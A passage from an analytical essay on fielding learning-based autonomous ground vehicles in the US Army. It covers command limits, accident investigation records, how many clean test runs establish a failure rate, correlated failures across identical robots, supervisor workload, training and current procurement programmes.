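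Approving authorities are also under pressure to move quickly. On 1 October 2026, the acting Secretary of the Army called for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

### Command in place of control

Many proposals for regulating autonomous weapons call for meaningful human control. Hepworth and colleagues find that definitions of such control usually require trained and well-informed operators, the means and time to intervene, a system that has proved predictable in tests, and accountability throughout the system's life. The sergeant often lacks the time to intervene, and jamming would make it impossible to do so.

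They propose "meaningful human command" instead, which extends mission command to machines that act within limits the commander sets. Devitt introduced the term in 2023 for a related idea modelled on advance directives, in which patients state what treatment they would accept.

Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a fictional robot that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly under trees. The robot's orders are to value concealment over speed, and to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The robot asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through at first, so it starts the detour without approval. It is already partway along when the commander receives the message and approves the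 detour.

A similar order could have told the wingman to stay 100 metres from any building and to ask before leaving its planned track. The captain would then be responsible for those limits, or for leaving them out, and he would have set them while he still had time to think. This would place responsibility on someone with real control, which relying on a sergeant with four screens does not do.

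Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, but if it had led through the farmyard, the commander might have approved it only after the farmer was dead, too late to control the choice. The order would have to separate limits that the robot may relax when the link fails, such as journey time, from those it may never relax, such as distance from houses. The software would also have to recognise a house, and the example is fictional, so it isn't evidence that a real robot would. Hepworth and colleagues also want accountability to rest on the controls of the whole team, which could make it harder to see who chose a bad limit.

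### Records for an investigator

To work out who is responsible for the farmer's death, an investigator has to reconstruct what each person knew and could do before it happened.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Orders, with the map, deadline and areas off limits | Did the captain know about the farm, and could he have excluded it? |
| Software version, settings and date of the last update | Was this the software that the army had tested and approved? |
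| Test reports, handbook and approval papers | Who knew that the vehicle missed people behind walls, and whom did they tell? |
| Routes the software considered, with their scores | Why did it prefer the farmyard to the wood? |
| Sensor data, and how the software classified it | Did the vehicle detect the farmer, and as what? |
| Alerts and pictures on the console, the sergeant's inputs and the state of the link | Did she have a real chance to stop it? |

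The console records need to cover all four vehicles. A log from the wingman alone would make it look as if the sergeant had nothing else to watch. All the clocks must also agree to within about a second, because whether she could have acted depends on a few seconds.

An investigator doesn't need all of a vehicle's sensor data. A vehicle that collects four terabytes an hour, as DARPA's did, produces about 670 gigabytes in the ten minutes before an accident, which fits on a single drive. The software may have chosen the farmyard earlier than that, so the vehicle should also keep its much smaller log of route decisions for the whole mission. It should store both on board because its communications link could fail during the accident.

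With the exact software and sensor data, engineers can replay the approach and change one thing at a time. If the vehicle avoids the farm when given five more minutes to reach the ridge, the captain's deadline mattered. If it fails to brake whatever the deadline, they should look at the developer's training and tests. If the network has kept learning since the accident, they can do this only if someone saved a copy from that afternoon.

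Current American rules require only some of these records. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. These records could help trace a fault in the wingman's code, but the requirement doesn't cover what a vehicle sensed or what a sergeant saw.

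The approval papers may be the hardest to obtain from outside the military. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon under the directive (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). A U.S. congressional provision calls for written notice to the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver of the directive, including the reason and expected duration. Sparrow argues that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why, but a notice to the committees wouldn't by itself give the farmer's family that information.

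## What a unit needs before it relies on a learning-based wingman

Before soldiers rely on a wingman, someone has to find out how often it fails, and a few weeks of good runs aren't enough to tell. A robot that fails on average once in 100 runs has a 74% chance of getting through a month of daily runs without a failure, but a 97% chance of failing at least once over a year.

### How many clean runs are enough

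If a robot fails each run with probability p, regardless of earlier results, its chance of completing n runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot with a 5% failure rate would complete ten clean runs 60% of the time, so ten clean runs are weak evidence against a rate that high. It would complete 100 clean runs only 0.6% of the time, so after 100 of them a 5% failure rate is hard to believe.

By convention, statisticians reject any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives would produce it exactly 5% of the time:

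(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The second line takes the natural logarithm of both sides, and the third uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If a robot completes n runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that a robot fails on fewer than 1% of its runs, an army needs 300 runs without a failure.

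| Clean runs, with no failures | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 95% figure means that a robot that fails on more than 1% of its runs has less than a 5% chance of passing a 300-run test. It does not mean that a robot that passed has a 95% chance of being reliable, because that chance also depends on how many of the robots tested were unreliable.

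If the robot fails once, the army needs about 470 runs in total, with no other failures, to support the same claim. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half of what the army would accept, completes 300 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. A fair test therefore needs more than 300 runs and must allow for a few failures, unless the robot is far better than the standard requires.

The army also has to decide what counts as a clean run. It is safer to count a supervisor's takeover as a failure, because counting it as clean could hide an error. By that standard, the Lava regiment's supply run was not clean, because an operator drove 7% of the way.

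Nearly all of the evidence for relying on a learning-based wingman has to come from its own record. Armies don't ask a new truck driver for 300 clean runs, because an examiner already knows a lot about people and can learn a lot from a short drive. A driver who slows for a kerb and gives way to pedestrians will also know, without a test, that a flat brown surface after heavy rain may be deep water. A learned network might handle the kerb perfectly and still drive into the water.

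Engineers can copy the robot, which gives it one advantage over a soldier. Thirty vehicles with the same software can make ten runs each and build a 300-run record within days, whereas one soldier's clean runs are weak evidence of how another soldier will drive. But if all 30 vehicles follow each other down one dry track, the evidence is closer to a single run than to 30.

### What makes an old record unreliable

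In the earlier example of a supervisor deciding when to watch, the robot erred on 0.2% of kilometres on gravel and 5% in flooded fields. On a test course that is 95% gravel and 5% flooded field, it would err on 0.44% of kilometres overall. If a wet spring floods half of its routes, the same software would err on 2.6% of kilometres, about six times as many.

Army officials have said that performance depends on terrain. In December 2025 the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said that some vendors' software was very good off-road and others' was very good on roads, according to Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025). In November 2026 soldiers in Hawaii tested resupply robots from six companies. MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements* reports that some of the robots lacked mobility or carried their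 weight too high to stay stable. Colonel Shermoan Daiyan, one of the officials involved, said a system that struggles in Hawaii's jungle could still be useful in Europe.

These remarks are weak evidence about learned driving. The faults in Hawaii were in the vehicles' bodies, and Miller gave no figures. The published accounts also don't compare failure rates on familiar and unfamiliar ground. This evidence supports testing each kind of terrain separately, but it can't show how much worse a trained network performs when the terrain changes.

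Testing each combination of conditions separately quickly becomes time-consuming. Four kinds of ground, three kinds of weather, and day and night make 24 combinations, which would need 7,200 clean runs at 300 each. A platoon with four wingmen, each making three runs a day, would take 600 days. In practice, the unit needs fewer runs because some evidence carries over between conditions. For example, a robot that steers by lidar supplies its own light, so its daytime record on dry gravel is fairly good evidence for the same gravel at night.

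An enemy can also make test results unreliable by deceiving the robot. Suppose the software wrongly classifies one patch of ground in 1,000 as passable. Testing would correctly give an error rate of 0.1% per patch. But an enemy who learns what such a patch looks like can build one on every track the robot is likely to use, and the measured rate would then no longer predict how often the robot makes this error.

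More ordinary tests won't show how an enemy could fool a learned driver, but an army can pay people to try. Part of this practice already exists. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes how the U.S. Army's first robotics platoon, 18 infantry soldiers based at Fort Moore, Georgia, trained against an opposing force that could fight however it liked. To find a learned driver's weaknesses, such a force would need time with the robot itself, as an enemy would have after capturing one.

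A software update can also void the record, because the 300 runs tested software that the robot no longer uses. Engineers can recover some of the evidence by feeding old sensor recordings to the new version and checking where it makes different choices. The old runs still provide some evidence where the choices match, but the places where they differ need fresh runs, because the recording shows only the view along the old route and soon stops being useful.

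### Four robots running one model

If four human drivers each err independently on 5% of missions, the chance that all four err on the same mission is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. Four robots with the same trained network may respond in the same way to the same ground. In the extreme case, where the robots also have a 5% error rate but always err together, all four err on one mission in 20.

| Result of a mission | Four drivers, independent errors | Four robots, identical errors |
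|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 18.5% | 5% |
| All four fail | 0.0006% | 5% |
| Average number of failures | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Identical robots do better than human drivers when a plan needs all four vehicles to arrive, succeeding 95% of the time compared with about 81%. But if one load of ammunition would be enough, the robots are 8,000 times as likely as the human drivers to leave the unit with nothing.

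Most real cases fall in between. The robots will cross slightly different ground, and human drivers share some causes of error, such as fog or a bad map. But even a few shared causes make it much more likely that all four robots fail together. If only a fifth of each robot's failures come from something that affects all four, such as fresh snow that the software misclassifies, all four fail on about one mission in 100.

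Because identical robots can fail in the same way, an army should also count its tests differently. Four identical robots crossing the same field together is closer to one test than four. An error by one robot is also a warning about every other robot with the same software. If a platoon's wingman drives into a pond, the platoon should tell every other platoon the same day. That report would be much less useful if a tired soldier had made the mistake, since other soldiers might not repeat it.

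A commander can reduce the risk by sending the robots along different routes, having a person drive one of them, or mixing software from two suppliers. Using two suppliers would require two sets of tests, and soldiers would have to learn how both systems behave. The suppliers' software must also actually differ. Forterra and Overland AI are both in an Army project for clearing minefields (John, 2026, *U.S. Army selects four contractors for Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability*) and another for supplying infantry (John, 2026, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*), so a minefield robot and a supply robot on the same battlefield could have closely related software.

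### Introducing soldiers to the robot

The cadets at West Point had a couple of minutes to get to know their robot, and the tank crewmen at Fort Bliss had half a day. Young and Winstead report that soldiers in the robotics platoon became proficient with all of their equipment in a week and mastered it, including troubleshooting, in about two weeks. The soldiers first had help from the makers' representatives, then planned missions without troops in the field, and finally fought practice battles.

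Two weeks is probably too short an introduction to a wingman that picks its own routes. Soldiers teleoperated the platoon's robot dog and throwable robot, and either teleoperated its small drones or had them follow waypoints. Soldiers can learn such controls in days, but learning to predict a machine's choices takes many runs on varied ground. A longer introduction would require more than the soldiers' time, since Young and Winstead note that a robotics platoon also needs airspace and several kinds of radio frequency to train.

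A unit's introduction to the robot should include failures. A soldier who watches 20 runs by a robot with a 2% failure rate has a 67% chance of seeing no failures, and may finish training trusting it too much. Webb and Hunt recommend teaching a team beforehand what a robot can do and where it may fail, but they haven't measured the effect, and they leave open whether this works best hours, days or weeks before a mission. The tunnel experiment gives their recommendation some support, since people who knew more about robots gave the machine longer to recover.

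Trainers can stage a failure by sending the robot towards ground it is known to misread, with someone ready to stop it. This will damage some vehicles, and soldiers will see only failures that trainers already know about. A simulator costs less, and Yurkovich and colleagues suggest a training game for this kind of familiarization. But they acknowledge that simulations lack real-world noise, which may cause the error.

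Soldiers who never touch the controls also need training. When the robotics platoon worked with riflemen, its ground robots were supposed to meet the enemy first and draw fire. Young and Winstead report that soldiers in the leading rifle platoon often opened fire before the robots could do this. The riflemen may have distrusted the robots, or they may have reacted as they had always trained to, but in either case the robots' operators could not have corrected the problem alone.

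### Releasing autonomy one kind of ground at a time

A unit can decide how much autonomy to allow the wingman on each type of terrain. It could let the wingman drive itself on gravel once its record there is good enough, keep a supervisor watching on forest tracks, and have a person drive through flooded fields.

How good the record has to be depends on what a failure would do. If a supply robot travels alone and a failure would lose only its load, a 10% failure rate may be acceptable, and 30 clean runs can show that. If a vehicle drives among soldiers on foot, the army may want its chance of hitting someone to be below 0.1% per run, which takes 3,000 clean runs to show. When the alternative is to send a person across a minefield, a commander may reasonably use a robot with hardly any record.

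Webb and Hunt argue that a team should decide before a mission when the level of autonomy will change. In their scheme, a robot might search a building by itself but hand over to a person when it faces a moral choice, such as whether to keep watching a target or help evacuate a civilian. Rules like these leave the supervisor fewer decisions to make under pressure. But a robot whose software mistakes a pond for flat ground won't hand over at the water's edge, so where people know the terrain, a boundary marked on the map is a safer trigger.

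Restricting autonomy also has drawbacks. The supervisor has to drive by hand in the worst conditions, with less practice than a full-time driver. If jamming cuts the link in a flooded field, the robot has to stop there, and the unit loses the main benefit of autonomy where it may need it most.

After a software update, the wingman should go back to supervised driving on each kind of ground until it has requalified. This delays the use of the new version. Suppose the old version fails on 2% of runs and the new one on 1%. A platoon that makes 12 runs a day would have about three extra failures if it kept the old version for 25 days while another unit completed 300 test runs. The delay is justified if the new version may have a serious unknown fault, but not if the update only corrects a label on the console. Requalification should therefore depend on how much of the driving has changed, as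 shown by the replayed recordings.

### Who is driving, and how many robots one person can supervise

A wingman that switches between software and a human driver needs to show who is in control. Otherwise the supervisor may assume that the software is braking while it is waiting for her command. A marker on her console has few drawbacks, but it doesn't help a rifleman about to walk in front of the vehicle. A light on the hull would help him, but it might also help an enemy with a night sight. A short radio call whenever control changes may be the best compromise for troops nearby, though it would add radio traffic. There is little evidence for any of these signals, since neither the Marine trial nor the West Point trial tested one. The main reasons to have one are the confusion at Fort Bliss and investigators' need to know afterwards who was driving.

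The evidence is somewhat better for limits on the number of robots per person. In the robotics platoon, each armed ground robot had an operator and a team leader who acted as gunner. The ground section used nine people for three armed robots and two robot dogs. A colonel at Fort Moore said in 2024 that the Army sometimes needed two soldiers per robot and wanted one soldier to control many, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*.

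The same goal has proved difficult with drones. Colonel Ryan Bell's brigade of the 101st Airborne Division rehearsed breaching defences with robots at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. He said that having one soldier fly three drones "didn't work that well", according to Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026). His reconnaissance company later flew three to five per operator with fewer problems, and he wants 15 to 30. Ground robots may need help more often than drones because they can get stuck in mud.

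How often each robot needs help sets a rough limit on how many one person can supervise. Suppose each wingman needs help 10% of the time, independently of the others. With four wingmen, two or more will need the supervisor at once about 5% of the time. With eight, this rises to 19%. Both figures are too low, because robots that run the same software and reach the same snowfield together are likely to need help at the same time. A platoon could start with two robots per supervisor and add more as it learns from its own logs how often requests for help overlap. That takes more soldiers than the Army would like, since needing fewer soldiers is one of the main reasons to buy autonomous vehicles.

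### One squad's robot or a shared pool

A squad with its own robot uses it every day, learns its quirks and has a reason to look after it. Pooling the robots instead lets a squad take another when its robot breaks down.

Pooling robots can make them much more available than assigning one to each squad. Suppose a company has nine squads and nine robots, each of which works on 80% of days. A squad with its own robot has no working robot one day in five. If breakdowns are independent and only four squads need a robot on a given day, a pool can supply all four 99.7% of the time.

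If robots had been pooled, Brady, the technician who had learned one robot's controls, would have lost the use of much of what he knew. A squad loses less when every vehicle runs the same software. Pooling may also weaken attachment to a particular machine. Webb and Hunt expect people to meet so many robots that they will seldom have time to build trust in one. They may then have to rely on what they already know about whoever supplied it, such as a branch of the armed forces.

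Yurkovich and colleagues propose a compromise in which a Marine battalion would keep its vehicles in a "RoboPool", much like its motor pool, while each Marine would keep the software he had trained and load it into whichever vehicle was available. The Army's experimental platoon instead kept its specialists together. A battalion could use the platoon whole or split it in two. Young and Winstead consider it less effective to attach the platoon's air and ground parts separately to other units.

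For a standard wingman, a shared pool of robots looks like a better choice than one robot per squad, as long as the same supervisors keep working with the same squads. The experience they share is harder to replace than a robot. The case for one robot per squad is stronger if the squad works far from any depot, where a pool can't deliver a spare.

A unit needs a rule on when to recover a stranded robot, written before soldiers become attached to the robot or come under fire. A simple rule would be that nobody leaves cover to recover a robot unless losing it would endanger people. The evidence that units need such a rule is indirect. It consists of the technicians' mild attachment to their robots and the Roomba owners who rescued a robot from under a chair.

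The rule could be expensive. The Army has set a ceiling of $650,000 per vehicle for one planned ground robot, according to The Defense Post's *US Army Seeks Ground Drone Prototype for Brigade-Level Support*. Bell's brigade builds its drones for about $750 each, and he compares them to artillery shells. An enemy that captured a wingman could also look for whatever fools its software, and any weakness would affect every vehicle running that software. Engineers could have the robot erase its software on command, but a lost link could block the command, and an automatic trigger might erase the software on a robot that was only stuck.

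### Letting users train their robot

Standard driving software may not suit every squad. Yurkovich and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by two Marine captains that left several choices to the robot, including its place in the formation, its speed and whether to avoid an obstacle or pass near it. The right choices depend on the situation, and a Marine who has to make them every time is controlling the robot again.

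Under one proposal, a robot would arrive like a newly trained Marine, able to avoid obstacles and follow basic infantry techniques, and learn the rest from its squad. It could adopt a new behaviour only during a pause in operations, after demonstrating it in a virtual environment and getting a person's approval. This check would catch an obvious mismatch, such as a route along a skyline, but not a mistake that occurs once in 200 runs, because nobody would watch that many demonstrations.

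The evidence that training a robot makes people trust it more is mixed. Yurkovich and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which people repeatedly picked the best of several computer-trained programs and came to trust the results more. That experiment did not extend to a live robot. In the Marines' trial, believing they had trained the robot made no clear difference to their trust.

The main argument against letting each squad train its own version is the amount of testing required. With 30 versions, showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 9,000 clean runs, 300 for each, instead of 300 in total. Separate versions would make it less likely that every robot fails at once, but only if the squads' training changed the part of the software that fails. Otherwise, every version would share the original's blind spots.

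A few tested settings would be a better start. An army could, for example, offer one that favours concealment, one that protects the hull and one that saves time. Testing all three separately would take 900 clean runs. The concealment setting would have suited the soldiers at Fort Bliss. But some squads will want a behaviour that none of the settings provides.

### What the U.S. Army is buying and testing

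The Army's main attempt at an armed wingman was the Robotic Combat Vehicle. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes plans for it to scout ahead of crewed fighting vehicles and guard their flanks, under the control of operators riding in those vehicles. The Army cancelled the competition in 2025. Two months later, senators still included $19 million for six of the vehicles in a draft defence bill (Minadeo, 2025, *Senate authorizers still want the Army to buy six RCVs next year*).

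That August the Army asked industry for a cheaper successor, the Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle, for its armoured brigades. It wants a vehicle that can be driven remotely but can also follow troops, guard an area or move between points by itself. Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort* describes the aim as prototypes for a "limited operational assessment" that could lead to production.

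Breaking Defense's *Army selects four companies for new autonomous breaching program* (2026) mentions the "reboot" of the combat vehicle programme, but lists breaching, supply and fires as the Army's current priorities for autonomy. Most contracts since then have been for robots that clear mines or carry loads.

| Project | What the robot is for | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle | Following troops, guarding, moving between points | Request to industry in August 2025 |
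| Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability | Clearing minefields and obstacles | Four firms chosen in July 2026; unit assessment in early 2027 |
| Project Sustainment | Carrying supplies on dangerous routes | Five firms chosen in July 2026 |
| Infantry Last Tactical Mile | Resupply and evacuating the wounded | Six firms chosen in August 2026; unit assessment in early 2027 |
| Autonomous Transport Vehicle System | Driving heavy supply trucks | Prototypes due with a unit by mid-fiscal 2027 |

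Carnegie Robotics won the Army's truck contract, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. Seck (2026) reports in *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* that the Marine Corps has also moved towards production, with a $20 million contract for its first such vehicles.

By December 2025 the Army had dropped its own autonomy software, the Robotic Technology Kernel, and it now relies on commercial products. Earlier that year it signed three contracts worth about $15.5 million to fit such software to infantry vehicles, with soldiers due to evaluate the results in May 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI Nab Army Contracts For Autonomous Ground Vehicles*. It later let the firms use any vehicle. Competition may produce better driving, but each firm will want to update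 its product on its own schedule. Contracts should therefore let the Army keep a tested version and refuse a new one until it has requalified.

Training has moved more slowly than procurement. The most detailed public account is still Young and Winstead's January 2025 article in the Army's *Infantry* magazine, which describes one experimental company's practice, not doctrine. They assign responsibility for robotics doctrine and training to the commander of the Maneuver Center of Excellence, the Army's infantry and armour school. The Army's concept for mixing soldiers and robots in one formation came under review at the end of 2025, so a commander who receives wingmen in 2027 may have to write many of the unit's rules himself.

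The Hawaii trial included a form of requalification. Companies had about 45 days to improve their robots before an operational assessment, and Colonel Christopher Hill, who ran the competition, told reporters he fully expected them to be better next time. The Army will then use the assessment of the changed robots, not the November results alone, to decide what to buy.

Hill also said that soldiers have the most say in which companies advance. Soldiers are good at finding everyday faults, such as a vehicle that tips over or an engine that is too loud, but they will seldom see an error that occurs once in 100 runs. The breaching and infantry supply projects also plan to use a unit's feedback to inform the production decision. If that unit makes 60 supply runs without a failure, the Army will know only that the failure rate is probably below 5%. To show that it is probably below 1%, units would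 need another 240 runs without a failure, using the same version of the software.
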